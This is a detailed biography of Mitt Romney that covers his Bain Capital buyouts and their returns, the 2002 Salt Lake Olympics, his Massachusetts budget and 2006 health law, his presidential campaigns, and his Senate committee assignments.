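# Mitt Romney: a professional biography, from Bain Capital and the Massachusetts governorship to the US Senate

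## Harvard, Bain Capital and the Salt Lake Olympics (1971–2002)

Mitt Romney (born 1947) is an American businessman and retired Republican politician. He led the investment firm Bain Capital from 1984 to 1999 and ran the organizing committee of the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City from 1999 to 2002. He served as governor of Massachusetts from 2003 to 2007, won the Republican presidential nomination in 2012, and represented Utah in the US Senate from 2019 to 2025.

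### From consulting to Bain Capital

In 1971 Romney enrolled in a new joint program at Harvard's law and business schools. He had planned to get only the business degree, but his father George, a former governor of Michigan and by then US housing secretary, insisted that a law degree would be more valuable. Romney earned both degrees in 1975, finishing in the top 5% of his business school class, and joined the Boston Consulting Group, which analyzed companies' finances to help them cut costs and gain market share. Two years later he moved to a rival, Bain & Company. Bain's consultants stayed until the client had put their advice into practice, while most consultants at the time wrote a report and left, according to the Boston Globe's 2007 series on Romney, which the Deseret News reprinted.

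The founder, Bill Bain, saw his clients' share prices rise faster than their competitors' and decided that consulting fees captured only a small part of the value his firm created. He turned to private equity, which meant investing in whole companies, usually to change how they operated and sell them at a profit. In the spring of 1983 he asked Romney to lead the new venture, but Romney balked because he did not want to risk his position, earnings and reputation on an experiment. Bain then promised him his old job and salary if it failed, plus any raises he had missed, and agreed to say publicly, as a cover story, that the consulting firm needed him back. Bain Capital opened in 1984 with $37 million and a staff of seven.

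Romney was just as careful with other people's money. Any partner could veto a deal, and at weekly meetings he argued against proposals so doggedly that one partner later admitted he had occasionally wanted to punch him in the nose. By 1986 the firm had invested very little. That year it backed Thomas Stemberg, a former supermarket executive who wanted to sell discounted office supplies in large stores. Romney called businesses to ask what they spent on supplies and concluded that Stemberg had overestimated the market. Stemberg replied that the people he had called didn't know what they spent. Bain Capital went back, added up the invoices, and found that Stemberg seemed to be right.

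The first Staples store opened in May 1986 with $650,000 from Bain Capital. Stemberg confirmed to Fortune (2012) that Bain was one of four original outside investors. The firm invested about $2 million altogether and sold its stake a few years later for more than $13 million, a nearly sevenfold return.

Staples became the deal Romney cited most, but he soon steered the firm away from start-ups. He disliked investments whose success depended on "something that was out of our control," such as whether a scientist could make a technology work. Established companies had cash-flow records that analysts could study, which suited a firm of former consultants. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, said in a public radio report carried by KIOS that Bain Capital was among the first to examine a company's operations before as well as after buying it.

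### How a leveraged buyout pays

The firm's main business became the leveraged buyout, in which investors buy a company mostly with money borrowed against the company's own assets. In a hypothetical example that ignores interest and fees, investors buy a company for $100 million, using $20 million of their own money (the equity) and $80 million of debt. Over the next few years, the company uses $30 million of its earnings to reduce the debt to $50 million. If the investors then sell the company for $120 million, they repay the lenders and keep $70 million, 3.5 times their stake. A buyer who had paid the full $100 million in cash and kept the $30 million of earnings would have $150 million, 1.5 times the original investment. If the company instead sells for $50 million, the lenders take all of it and the investors get nothing, while the cash buyer would still have $80 million, including the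 earnings.

Owners can also take money out before they sell. Suppose the same company, with its debt down to $50 million, borrows another $30 million and pays it to the investors as a dividend. The investors have now received 1.5 times what they put in, whatever happens next. If the company's value then falls to $50 million, it will still owe $80 million, and the lenders will bear the shortfall.

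One of Bain Capital's first buyouts, the wheel maker Accuride, shows how much borrowing can magnify a return. The firm bought Accuride from Firestone in 1986 and sold it eighteen months later, turning $5 million into more than $120 million. Accuride's earnings rose 25% after Bain Capital revamped production and restructured executive pay, but that increase alone would not multiply a stake twenty-four times. In *The Romney Files*, the financial journalist Brett Arends (2012) cites newspaper reports that the firm had put down just 3% of the price.

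### Ampad and Dade Behring

Bain Capital invested $5 million to buy American Pad & Paper, or Ampad, from the Mead Corporation in 1992. It planned a "roll-up," in which Ampad would buy other makers of office paper, increase its sales and cut overlapping costs. Ampad borrowed heavily for each purchase, and its debt rose from $11 million in 1993 to nearly $400 million by 1999. In 1995, some months after closing an Indiana plant and firing roughly 200 workers, Ampad borrowed to buy another company and to pay Bain Capital and its investors more than $60 million. It also paid Bain Capital $2 million a year in management fees, plus additional fees for each acquisition. When Ampad sold shares to the public in 1996, Bain Capital collected another $2 million fee and sold some of its own shares for $45 million to $50 million.

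Ampad's sales then fell because foreign competitors undercut it and superstores, including Staples, had grown large enough to push its prices down. Ampad went bankrupt, and Bain Capital's remaining third of the shares became worthless. The firm and its investors still gained more than $100 million in total, according to the Globe's series. Fortune (2011) reported that Romney said in a later presidential debate that Ampad didn't go bust on his watch. He was right about the date of the bankruptcy, but the borrowing and the payments came earlier, while he ran Bain Capital.

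Dade Behring is a less one-sided case, because the business did well for years. In 1994, a group led by Bain Capital paid about $450 million for Dade, a maker of blood-testing machines. Bain Capital contributed about $30 million of that. The New York Times reconstructed the deal in a 2011 report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *After a Romney deal, profits and then layoffs*. Some of Romney's colleagues wanted a quick sale, but he chose to expand. Dade bought DuPont's diagnostics division in 1996 and the German company Behring in 1997. Annual sales rose from $614 million in 1995 to $1.3 billion in 1998, while long-term liabilities rose from $298 million to $816 million.

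In 1998 the firm tried to cash out but turned down a $1.9 billion offer from a rival buyout company as too low. Instead, in April 1999, Dade borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars to buy back half of its investors' shares. Bain Capital received $242 million, eight times its investment. Romney had left two months before, but he still owned 16.5% of the partnership that held the stake. Dade filed for bankruptcy in 2002 and emerged within months. It had cut about 1,700 American jobs. Robert Brightfelt, a former Dade president who collected more than $1 million from the buyback, said the payout "was too large, because it pushed us into bankruptcy." Another former executive, Mark Wolsey-Paige, defended the layoffs as the result of merging companies with duplicate staffs and judged the whole episode very positive.

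Four of the ten companies in which Bain Capital invested the most under Romney went bankrupt, and the firm made money on three of those four, so these two cases were not unusual. The figures below come from a 2000 prospectus, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Top 10 moves at Romney’s Bain Capital* (2012).

| Company | Invested | Returned | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDi, circuit boards | $40.6 million | $69.8 million | 2003 |
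| Dade, medical diagnostics | $26.7 million | $229.9 million | 2002 |
| Alliance Entertainment, music distribution | $25.1 million | $10.0 million | 1997 |
| GS Industries, steel | $24.5 million | $58.4 million | 2001 |

When GS Industries failed, the federal pension insurer had to put $44 million into its pension fund, according to a Reuters report that Arends cites. Defenders of the firm point out that more than 40 other steel companies failed between 1994 and 2004.

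### Returns, failures and jobs

By 1999 Bain Capital had 115 employees and managed $4 billion. Its admirers often quote an average internal rate of return of 113% a year on realized investments, meaning those already sold. An internal rate of return is the yearly growth rate that would turn the money paid in into the money paid out. The 113% figure makes the firm's results look better than they were because it excludes unsold failures and because a quick, profitable sale produces a very high annual rate. In 1996, for example, the firm and a partner bought the credit-reporting company Experian and sold it seven weeks later. Bain Capital got back $252 million on the $88 million it had put in, which the prospectus expressed as an annual return of 6,636%.

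Arends instead started from dollar amounts. Clients put in about $900 million between 1984 and 1998, and the investments gained about $2.4 billion. He thinks clients got back about $2.7 billion after fees, or three times what they put in. If the average dollar stayed invested for five to seven years, as people with knowledge of the firm told him, clients earned between 17% and 25% a year. The stock market returned nearly 20% a year over the same period, and anyone who had bought shares with borrowed money would have done better. His estimate depends heavily on the holding period, which comes from unnamed sources, but it is much closer than the 113% figure to what clients received.

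The failure rate also depends on how failures are counted. The Wall Street Journal followed 77 companies from Romney's years and found that 22% had gone bankrupt or closed within eight years of the first investment, and that Bain Capital lost all its money in another 8%. Ten deals produced more than 70% of the gains, according to the same study, as quoted in National Review. Bain Capital replied that fewer than 5% of its companies had filed for bankruptcy. Kiely (2012), in *Gillespie Twists the Facts on Bain Capital*, explains that the firm counted all 350 companies from its 28-year history, but only bankruptcies that happened while it was in control. The Journal also counted companies that failed after Bain Capital had given up control.

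Nobody knows whether the companies gained or lost jobs overall. Many never published their accounts, and Bain Capital itself told investors that net job growth across a portfolio is hard to calculate precisely. It is also hard to say how much credit Bain Capital deserves for the jobs that were created. Staples employed more than 90,000 people by 2011, but it had other backers, a founder with the idea, and two decades of growth after Bain Capital sold out. Romney partly acknowledged this in 1994, when he claimed 10,000 jobs and stressed that he was "always very careful to use the words 'help create,'" as quoted in The Dish's *Who Is Mitt Romney?* (2012).

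Marc Walpow, a former managing partner, was blunter in the Los Angeles Times' *A closer look at Mitt Romney’s job creation record* (2011): "I never thought of what I do for a living as job creation." Romney defended layoffs in 2007 by saying that the medicine could be a little bitter but it saved the patient, and that a strong employer was the best security a family could have. That defense works for Dade's duplicate departments, but not for dividends that a company borrowed to pay. Romney said the same year that, given another chance, he would be more sensitive about taking payments from failing companies. His opponents used the layoffs against him as late as 2012.

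### The Bain & Company rescue and the 1994 Senate race

Romney's old consulting firm, Bain & Company, had borrowed heavily in the mid-1980s to buy out shares belonging to Bill Bain and the other founders. When a recession cut its revenue, it could barely make the debt payments. Its younger partners turned to Romney, who became chief executive in January 1991 while keeping his post at Bain Capital. He got the founders to give up control, return $30 million and surrender $100 million in notes they held against the firm. He stopped checks to suppliers to make payroll, renegotiated loans and leases, and laid off about 200 employees. The firm was profitable again within about a year. According to the Globe, he handed it over in 1991, but other accounts date his return to Bain Capital to December 1992.

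Part of the cost fell on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the creditors. It accepted nearly $5 million in cash to retire $15 million of debt, according to federal documents that Rolling Stone obtained and Salon's *Bain's secret bailout* (2012) summarized. Critics call this a bailout. The Globe had reported the resulting $10 million loss in October 1994, in an article quoted by Daily Kos, and added that bankers considered such debt forgiveness relatively routine when a borrower is near collapse. More awkwardly for Romney, his first restructuring had not lasted. Federal records from the time described the firm as having "no value as a going concern," according to the Rolling Stone account quoted by Reason.

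That Globe article appeared two weeks before the Senate election in which Romney challenged Ted Kennedy, the Democrat who had represented Massachusetts since 1962. Romney, an independent until October 1993, had taken leave from Bain Capital to run as a Republican. He campaigned as a businessman who had created jobs, and by September polls showed the two men about level. Then Ampad workers went on strike and asked him to intervene. He met them, against the advice of Bain Capital's lawyers, and said he had no active authority in the matter. Kennedy made the Ampad layoffs a theme of his campaign and won by 58% to 41%. Romney went back to Bain Capital the next day and told his brother that he never wanted to run again unless he could win.

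### The Salt Lake Olympics

Romney returned to public life in February 1999, when Utah's leaders hired him to run the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City after a scandal over the city's bid. Having lost an earlier bid to Nagano, the city's organizers had given members of the International Olympic Committee more than $1 million in cash, college tuition, medical care and other gifts to win the Games. Ten committee members resigned or lost their seats when this came out. Utah's leaders wanted a chief executive who knew business and law and had ties to the state and to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, to which most Utahns belonged. That spring, Romney told the head of one sponsor that if the Games failed, "I won't be anything anymore in public life."

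Romney left Bain Capital to run the Salt Lake Olympics, though securities filings listed him as the firm's chief executive and sole shareholder through 2002. Critics later took these filings as proof that he had stayed in charge. Fund documents from 2000, obtained by Fortune (2012), support his account that he no longer managed the firm's investments.

The Games were $379 million short of their revenue targets when Romney arrived, according to the Michael O. Leavitt Center for Politics & Public Service, named for Utah's governor at the time. Romney cut the budget from $1.45 billion to $1.32 billion. An early proposal to cut the sports venues' operating budget by about a third drew protests from the US Olympic Committee and winter sports bodies, which feared that athletes would have nowhere to train, the Deseret News reported. Smaller cuts were mostly symbolic, such as ending trustees' free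 buffet lunches and charging them $1 a slice for pizza. Romney also helped bring in more than $300 million of additional sponsorship, partly by creating over 20 new sponsor categories, such as an official cake mix. He solicited companies on whose boards he sat, including Staples, and denied that this was a conflict of interest.

Taxpayers paid for much of the rest. The most careful count is GAO's *Olympic Games* (2001), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which reviews federal spending for Congress. It put the direct cost of the Games at $1.9 billion, of which the organizing committee would cover about 70% and the federal government 18%, or $342 million. More than half of the federal money, $185 million, was for security. In constant dollars, the $342 million was the largest direct federal contribution to any of the four Olympics held in the United States since 1980, but it was a far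 smaller share of the total cost than the 50% at Lake Placid in 1980.

Another $1.1 billion of federal money went to highways, transit and similar projects. Officials told the auditors that the projects would have gone ahead anyway, but later. Sports Illustrated (2001) nonetheless attributed an estimated $1.5 billion in federal spending to the Games, close to the sum of GAO's two figures. The committee spent $3.5 million on lobbying, and in 2002 Romney boasted that he had "got record funds from the federal government," as PolitiFact recounts.

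The attacks of September 11, 2001 came five months before the opening ceremony. Romney worked with federal agencies on a security operation budgeted at about $300 million, helped secure another $34 million in federal aid, and persuaded wavering countries, including Japan, to send their teams. The Games took place safely in February 2002 and left the committee a surplus of nearly $100 million.

Romney called the Salt Lake Games the most troubled turnaround he had ever seen. The Globe disputed this in 2002, finding that $1 billion of the $1.268 billion budget, or 79%, was already on the books when he took over. A US Olympic Committee spokesman told the paper that the Games "were never in danger of being moved," according to the Deseret News. Robert Garff, who chaired the organizing committee and had known Romney since childhood, said the committee's budget was out of balance but that it had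 three years to fix that, and that he had felt no panic. Republican senator Bob Bennett of Utah, a Romney supporter, said most of the federal money was in place before Romney came.

The two sides disagree less about the numbers than their language suggests. Commitments of $1 billion would cover 69% of the $1.45 billion budget that Romney inherited, leaving a gap of about $450 million, somewhat more than the one he announced. So the gap existed, but the two sides dispute whether anyone else would have closed it. Fraser Bullock, Romney's deputy and a former Bain colleague, said that no sponsor had signed for more than a year and that without Romney the Games might have left taxpayers with a bill. The Christian Science Monitor's *Utah begins calculating political cost of scandal* reported at the time that the governor and the mayor had just declared the budget a success when Romney revealed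 the shortfall, which supports Bullock's view. But three years is a long time to find sponsors for an Olympics that already has a television contract, and there is little evidence for Romney's claim that the Games might not have happened in Salt Lake City at all. Ken Bullock, a trustee who fought Romney throughout and is no relation to Fraser, thought that Romney deserved credit, "just not as much as he thinks he does."

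## Governor of Massachusetts and presidential nominee (2003–2012)

### The 2002 election

When Romney returned from the Olympics, the Massachusetts Republican Party wanted to replace Jane Swift, the acting governor since 2001. She was so unpopular that a March 2002 poll put her more than 60 points behind Romney among Republican primary voters. She withdrew two days later, and he announced his candidacy within hours. Democrats tried to keep him off the ballot, arguing that he did not meet the state constitution's seven-year residency requirement because he had taken a property tax break as a resident of Utah. The state's ballot commission ruled unanimously in his favor.

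Romney ran as a moderate with "progressive" views, promised to protect abortion rights, and said he could save $1 billion of the state's $23 billion budget by eliminating waste and mismanagement. He spent more than $6 million of his own money, a state record, while his Democratic opponent, state treasurer Shannon O'Brien, had spent most of her funds in a crowded primary. Romney won by 49% to 44%. But Democrats held 85% of the seats in the legislature, well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so he could do little without their consent.

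### Closing the budget gap

State tax revenue had fallen by $2.4 billion, or nearly 15%, in fiscal 2002, after the stock market crash wiped out investors' capital gains. When Romney took office in January 2003, the fiscal year was half over and the budget was about $650 million short. The projected gap for the following year was $3 billion, and state law required a balanced budget. The legislature gave him temporary power to cut local aid and higher education funding mid-year, according to *State Responses to Budget Crisis in 2004* (Holahan, Bovbjerg and colleagues, 2004).

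Romney had to close only $1.2 billion of the $3 billion budget gap, according to the fact-checking article *More Mitt Missteps* (2007), because unexpected federal grants brought in $500 million and capital gains taxes came in $1.3 billion above forecast. Other accounts attribute the $1.3 billion to a broader tax increase that the legislature passed in 2002 and that Romney opposed as a candidate. This seems more likely, because revenue from the capital gains tax was only about a third of its pre-crisis level even after the legislature doubled the rate, according to *State Budget ’04* (Cardozo, Huff and Tepke, 2004), a report for the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation, a business-funded research group. If so, the tax increase that Democrats had already passed helped Romney keep his promise not to raise taxes.

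For fiscal 2004, Romney and the legislature agreed on about $400 million in higher fees, more than $100 million from closing corporate tax loopholes, and about $350 million in one-time shifts of money. They cut local aid by $230 million. They also held spending on Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people on low incomes, about $500 million below its previous trend, though it still grew by 9%. He vetoed about $200 million of other spending, but the legislature restored three-quarters of it. His mergers of state agencies and cuts to wasteful programs, which he later told voters had balanced the budget, saved only about $10.5 million.

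In a statement archived by The American Presidency Project, Romney's campaign later said that fees made up about 10% of the solution and were not "broad-based by any means." The 10% figure is roughly right if the budget gap was $3 billion, but $400 million in fees would be a third of a $1.2 billion gap. The fees also reached ordinary residents. Revenue from registering property deeds rose from $16 million in 2001 to $186 million in 2004. Michael Widmer, the foundation's president, said in NPR's *As Governor, Romney Balanced Budget By Hiking Fees* that these were fees "the average citizen of Massachusetts would pay."

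The corporate changes are harder to classify. Alan LeBovidge, Romney's revenue commissioner, told NPR that banks had used one loophole to avoid all tax on their real estate income, and that closing it raised more than $100 million. That fits Romney's description. By 2005, however, he was proposing a third round of business tax increases. Cardozo, Huff and colleagues (2005) wrote in *State Budget ’05-’06* that these went "far beyond mere loophole closing." Fees and corporate taxes together brought in more than $700 million a year. In *Define “tax increase”*, Baumann (2007) rated Romney's claim to have cut spending "instead of raising taxes" half true.

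Some of the state's costs shifted to towns and students. State aid to localities fell by $617 million, or 10%, between fiscal 2002 and 2004, though some of that drop came before Romney took office. Towns laid off workers and raised property taxes, and the average homeowner's property tax bill rose 22% during his term. Public colleges raised their charges by 30% or more in a single year.

The state reported a surplus of $1.1 billion for fiscal 2004, but most of it came from one-time federal money and from putting too little into the pension fund. Only $230 million could be expected to recur, and by the next year the budget was out of balance again. Critics quoted by The Washington Times (2012) therefore called his measures one-time "revenue grabs," while some Democratic lawmakers praised him for balancing the books. In 2012 Barack Obama's campaign said Romney had left a $1.1 billion deficit.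 According to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama campaign omits key facts on Romney's Massachusetts record* (2012), this was wrong because the figure was a warning about the following year, and Romney left a balanced budget and a $2 billion reserve. The campaign's criticism of his jobs record was better supported. Employment grew by 1.5% during his term, compared with 5.3% nationally, which ranked Massachusetts 47th among the states, though economists doubt that governors have much influence on job growth.

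### The 2006 health law

Romney had not campaigned on health insurance, but he took it up partly because the federal government threatened to withhold $385 million in Medicaid money unless Massachusetts reduced the number of uninsured people whose care it was paying for. The state's fund for reimbursing hospitals that treated the uninsured also faced a shortfall of about $300 million by 2004. Romney reasoned that the government was already paying for these patients in the most expensive way, and that the same money could help them buy insurance.

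Ted Kennedy, who had beaten Romney in the 1994 Senate race, became his most useful ally. The two men persuaded the Bush administration to let the state keep the federal money as long as it went toward coverage. Kennedy's support also encouraged Democratic legislators to work with a Republican governor despite their disagreements. The state senate wanted a modest expansion of coverage, and the house wanted a payroll tax on employers that didn't provide insurance, which Romney rejected.

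Romney's own contribution was the individual mandate, a requirement to have health insurance or pay a penalty. Massachusetts already required insurers to accept sick applicants, so healthy people could save money by waiting until they got sick to buy a policy. This left insurers with costlier customers and raised premiums. An analysis of the state's population, done for the administration by Massachusetts Institute of Technology economist Jonathan Gruber, suggested that the existing money could pay for the subsidies only if more people who could afford insurance bought it at full price. Romney presented the mandate as a matter of personal responsibility. The conservative Heritage Foundation had proposed a similar idea in 1989.

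The law that he signed on April 12, 2006, with Kennedy beside him, took effect in stages:

- In July 2006, the state expanded Medicaid, mainly for children.
- In October, it began to offer subsidized private plans to adults below the federal poverty level.
- In January 2007, it extended the subsidies, on a sliding scale, to adults with incomes up to three times the poverty level. A new agency, the Connector, set standards for the plans and helped people buy them.
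- The mandate applied from the 2007 tax year. The penalty began as the loss of a tax exemption worth $219 and later rose to as much as half the premium of the cheapest available plan. People who could not find an affordable plan were exempt.

Romney vetoed eight sections of the bill. He struck out dental and eyeglass benefits for adults on Medicaid, coverage for some elderly and disabled legal immigrants, and a $295-per-worker charge on businesses with 11 or more employees that offered no coverage. The legislature overrode all eight vetoes, so the law known as "Romneycare" includes several provisions he opposed.

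### What the law did

The law clearly increased coverage. By 2010, a state survey found that 98.1% of residents had insurance, compared with 83.3% nationally. Massachusetts already had a low uninsured rate before the law, so a fairer measure is the change relative to similar places. *Changes in Mortality After Massachusetts Health Care Reform* (Sommers, Long and Baicker, 2014) estimated that the share of working-age adults without insurance fell by 6.8 percentage points compared with the other New England states, a drop of more than half. Fewer people put off care because of cost, and slightly more described their health as very good or excellent.

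It is much less clear whether the law saved lives. Sommers and colleagues compared the change in mortality among adults aged 20 to 64 between 2001–2005 and 2007–2010 in the state's 14 counties with the change in 513 counties elsewhere that had similar populations, incomes, insurance rates and death rates. If mortality would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the reform.

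Mortality in Massachusetts fell by 2.9% relative to the comparison counties, or 8.2 deaths per 100,000 adults a year. Given the 6.8-point gain in coverage, that is about one death prevented each year for every 830 people who gained insurance. The pattern was also consistent with insurance being the cause. Deaths from treatable conditions fell more, by 4.5%, and the declines were larger in counties that had been poorer or had more uninsured people. Mortality did not change among people over 65, most of whom already had Medicare.

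However, only one state passed the reform, and a single state's death rate can drift away from the others' for many reasons. A reanalysis of the same data tested for this by picking 14 of the 527 counties at random, treating them as if they had the reform, and repeating the calculation. It did this a thousand times and got an effect at least as large in roughly 28% to 42% of the runs, depending on the statistical model. By that test, the fall in deaths could easily be chance, while the gain in coverage still holds up. The estimate is also surprisingly large. If all the benefit went to the newly insured, and they had previously died at the average rate, their risk of death fell by more than 40%. Two randomized trials of insurance had found little or no effect on mortality. The study is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the law saved lives, and it was too small to rule out a more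 modest benefit.

### Changes of position

Romney told Massachusetts voters in both 1994 and 2002 that he would protect abortion rights, whatever his personal view. In July 2005 he vetoed a bill to widen access to emergency contraception, and the legislature overrode him. By February 2006 he was calling himself a "pro-life governor." He dated his change of position to a November 2004 meeting with Douglas Melton, a Harvard stem cell researcher. Romney said Melton had dismissed the moral question because researchers "kill the embryos at 14 days." Melton denied discussing killing.

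Opponents in both parties called Romney's change of position on abortion opportunism, because he was preparing to run for president in a party whose primary voters mostly opposed abortion. His strategist, Michael Murphy, reinforced that criticism in 2005 by telling National Review that Romney had been "a pro-life Mormon faking it as a pro-choice friendly." Murphy later said he was describing what critics thought. Romney replied that he had honestly changed his mind and had kept his promise to leave the state's abortion laws alone. In a 2007 debate he complained that rivals were being "holier-than-thou" because they had opposed abortion for longer.

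The timing certainly helped him, but he had counseled women against abortion as a lay church leader in the 1980s, so his private view probably changed less than his view of what the law should be. He shifted in the same direction on other issues. He signed a permanent state ban on assault weapons in 2004, then joined the National Rifle Association in 2006. He had always opposed same-sex marriage, but in 2005 he dropped his support for a compromise that would have banned it while creating civil unions.

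Romney decided not to seek a second term and spent all or part of more than 200 days outside Massachusetts in 2006. His approval rating that November was 34%, among the lowest of any governor. Democrat Deval Patrick won the race to succeed him, beating Romney's lieutenant governor, Kerry Healey, by about 20 points.

### The 2008 campaign

Romney entered the presidential race in February 2007 and spent about $110 million, including some $45 million of his own. He planned to build momentum by winning Iowa and New Hampshire, but he finished second to Mike Huckabee in Iowa and to John McCain in New Hampshire. Many evangelical voters distrusted his Mormon faith, and he tried to address their concerns in a speech on religion that December. McCain attacked his changes of position and the $700 million in fees and corporate taxes he had raised as governor. Romney won Michigan and several smaller contests,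 lost Florida, and withdrew on February 7, 2008, two days after McCain took most of the largest states on Super Tuesday. He endorsed McCain a week later.

### Winning the 2012 nomination

By the time Romney ran again, his main achievement as governor had become a liability. The Affordable Care Act, which Obama signed in 2010, had the same main parts as the Massachusetts law: an individual mandate, subsidies, a marketplace for private plans and a larger Medicaid program. Gruber had advised on both. Republicans wanted to repeal the federal law, and Tim Pawlenty, one of Romney's rivals, called it "Obamneycare."

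Romney refused to disown his Massachusetts health care law. In a May 2011 speech in Michigan, he called it a state solution to a state problem and said the federal government had no business imposing one plan on fifty states. He added that Obama's law, unlike his, raised taxes and cut Medicare spending, and he promised to give every state a waiver from it on his first day in office. The distinction between state and federal power is real in American law, and many conservatives accept it, but it doesn't explain why a mandate would be sensible in Massachusetts and an attack on freedom elsewhere. Romney had also weakened his argument by urging Obama, in a 2009 newspaper article, to learn from Massachusetts and by recommending tax penalties as one way to get people insured.

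Romney won the nomination anyway, largely because conservatives never united behind someone else. Rick Perry, Herman Cain and Newt Gingrich each led the national polls for a time. Gingrich could not easily exploit the health law because he had supported a mandate himself. Rick Santorum was freer to attack it, and in March 2012 he called Romney the worst Republican in the country to run against Obama on the issue. Santorum won Iowa by 34 votes and carried much of the South and Midwest, but he had little money or organization. Romney narrowly won Michigan and Ohio after his campaign and the outside group supporting him bought far more advertising. He also moved right, describing himself as a "severely conservative" governor and suggesting that unauthorized immigrants would leave through "self-deportation." Santorum dropped out in April.

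The health law troubled Romney again in June, when the Supreme Court upheld the federal mandate as a tax. Republicans wanted to accuse Obama of raising taxes on the middle class. Romney's adviser Eric Fehrnstrom instead said that the payment was a penalty, because calling it a tax would imply that Romney had raised taxes in Massachusetts too. Two days later Romney said it was a tax, because the Court had said so.

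### The general election

Romney wanted the election to be about the weak economy and his business experience, but Obama's campaign focused on the kind of business he had been in. Republican rivals had already attacked Bain Capital in the primaries, with Perry calling such firms "vultures." In May, the Obama campaign began running advertisements with former workers from GS Industries, the bankrupt steel company. Some attacks went too far. One outside group's advertisement linked Romney to the death of a steelworker's wife from cancer, though she died about five years after the plant closed and had at one point had insurance through her own job. National polls moved little over the summer, so it is hard to say how many votes the attacks changed, but they made the next episode more damaging.

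On September 17 the magazine Mother Jones published a secret recording of Romney speaking to donors in Florida that May. He told them that 47% of Americans would vote for Obama "no matter what," that they were dependent on government and saw themselves as victims, and that they paid no income tax. "My job is not to worry about those people," he said. About 46% of households owed no federal income tax in 2011, but most of them paid payroll taxes, and many others were retired. This group also differed from Obama's supporters, since many older and lower-income voters were Republicans. Romney first said that he had put his point inelegantly, but in October he said that he had been "just completely wrong."

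He recovered some ground in the first debate, in Denver on October 3. Obama seemed listless, while Romney was well prepared and sounded more like the moderate he had been in 2002, promising not to reduce the share of taxes paid by the rich. In a CNN poll of viewers, 67% thought Romney had won and 25% chose Obama. The national race was soon close to even, although Obama kept small leads in most of the states that would decide it.

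In the last debate Obama mocked Romney for calling Russia "our number one geopolitical foe" that March, saying that the 1980s wanted their foreign policy back. Many Democrats and foreign policy experts had also thought the remark outdated. Opinion changed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Madeleine Albright, a former Democratic secretary of state, said in 2019 that she owed Romney an apology. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made him look even more farsighted. However, he had not predicted either attack. He had argued that Russia protected hostile governments at the United Nations, and he said at the time that a nuclear-armed Iran would be the greatest threat.

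On election day, November 6, the campaign relied on a new system called Orca. More than 30,000 volunteers at polling places were supposed to use a web page on their phones to record who had voted, so the campaign could call supporters who had not. The campaign had never tested it properly under election-day conditions. Some volunteers had the wrong passwords, others could not find the page, and the system broke down for part of the day. The failure was embarrassing because Romney was campaigning on his skill as a manager.

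Orca did not cost him the presidency, though. Obama won by 332 electoral votes to 206, and by 51% to 47% of the popular vote. If Romney had also won Florida, Ohio and Virginia, the three closest states he lost, he would have had 266 electoral votes, four short of a majority. Obama won every other state he carried by more than five points, including Massachusetts by 23.

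## Senator for Utah: committees, legislation and the votes against Trump (2016–2025)

### Opposing Trump, then accepting his endorsement

Romney considered a third presidential campaign but decided against it in January 2015. By March 2016 Donald Trump led the race for the Republican nomination. Romney had welcomed Trump's endorsement in 2012, but on March 3 he attacked Trump in a speech at the University of Utah, published as *Mitt Romney’s Donald Trump speech* (2016). He called Trump "a phony, a fraud" who lacked the temperament to be president. He predicted that Trump's plans, which included 35% tariffs, would cause a prolonged recession, and that nominating him would allow Hillary Clinton to win.

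Romney endorsed no candidate but advised Republicans to back whichever of Trump's rivals was strongest in their state, such as Marco Rubio in Florida and John Kasich in Ohio. If Trump then fell short of a majority of delegates, the party convention could pick someone else. WNYC's *Mitt Romney Calls Donald Trump 'A Phony, A Fraud'; Trump Hits Back* (2016) reports that Trump called Romney a "choke artist" the same afternoon.

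Kasich won Ohio, but Trump won Florida and then the nomination. Only some of Romney's predictions came true. Trump beat Clinton, and the economy kept growing until the pandemic in 2020. But Trump never released his tax returns, as Romney had predicted, and the public saw them only when a House committee published six years of returns in 2022.

After the election, Trump considered making Romney secretary of state. The two men met at Trump's golf club in New Jersey and later had dinner in New York, after which Romney praised Trump to reporters. Trump chose Rex Tillerson, the head of ExxonMobil, instead. Critics thought Romney had been ready to set aside his objections in return for a job, while his defenders thought an experienced secretary of state might restrain an inexperienced president. Romney said in February 2017 that Trump was "off to a very strong start" in keeping his promises, but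 that he had "no regrets" about the speech.

A year later Orrin Hatch, who had represented Utah in the Senate since 1977, announced his retirement. Romney entered the race in February 2018 and accepted Trump's endorsement. At the state convention in April, where party activists choose the nominee, he won 49.1% of the delegates, just behind Mike Kennedy, a state representative. Neither reached the 60% needed to win outright, so they faced each other in a primary of ordinary Republican voters, which Romney won by 71.7% to 28.3%. In November he beat Democrat Jenny Wilson by 62.6% to 30.9%.

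Days before he took office, Romney criticized Trump's character in a Washington Post article. He said he would support policies he thought good for Utah and the country, and would speak out when the president's conduct was divisive or dishonest. Ronna McDaniel, his niece and the chair of the Republican National Committee, called the article "disappointing and unproductive."

### Committee seats

The full-committee assignments below come from the Congressional Record (2019), the U.S. Senate's *Senate Calendars, Final* for 2021, and *Committee and Subcommittee Assignments for the One Hundred Eighteenth Congress* (Merlino, 2023). The subcommittee assignments come from the committees' own lists.

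| Congress | Full committees | Subcommittee posts |
|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–2021) | Foreign Relations; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs; Health, Education, Labor and Pensions; Small Business and Entrepreneurship | Chairman: Near East, South Asia, Central Asia and Counterterrorism |
| 117th (2021–2023) | Foreign Relations; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs; Health, Education, Labor and Pensions; Budget | Ranking member: East Asia, the Pacific and International Cybersecurity Policy |
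| 118th (2023–2025) | The same four as in the 117th | Ranking member: East Asia, the Pacific and International Cybersecurity Policy; Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight |

Romney chaired a subcommittee only in his first two years, when Republicans controlled the Senate. After that he was a ranking member, the subcommittee's senior member from the minority party. A ranking member has staff, questions witnesses early and usually invites some of them, but cannot schedule a hearing or force a vote. To change the law, Romney had to attach his ideas to bills that were likely to pass anyway.

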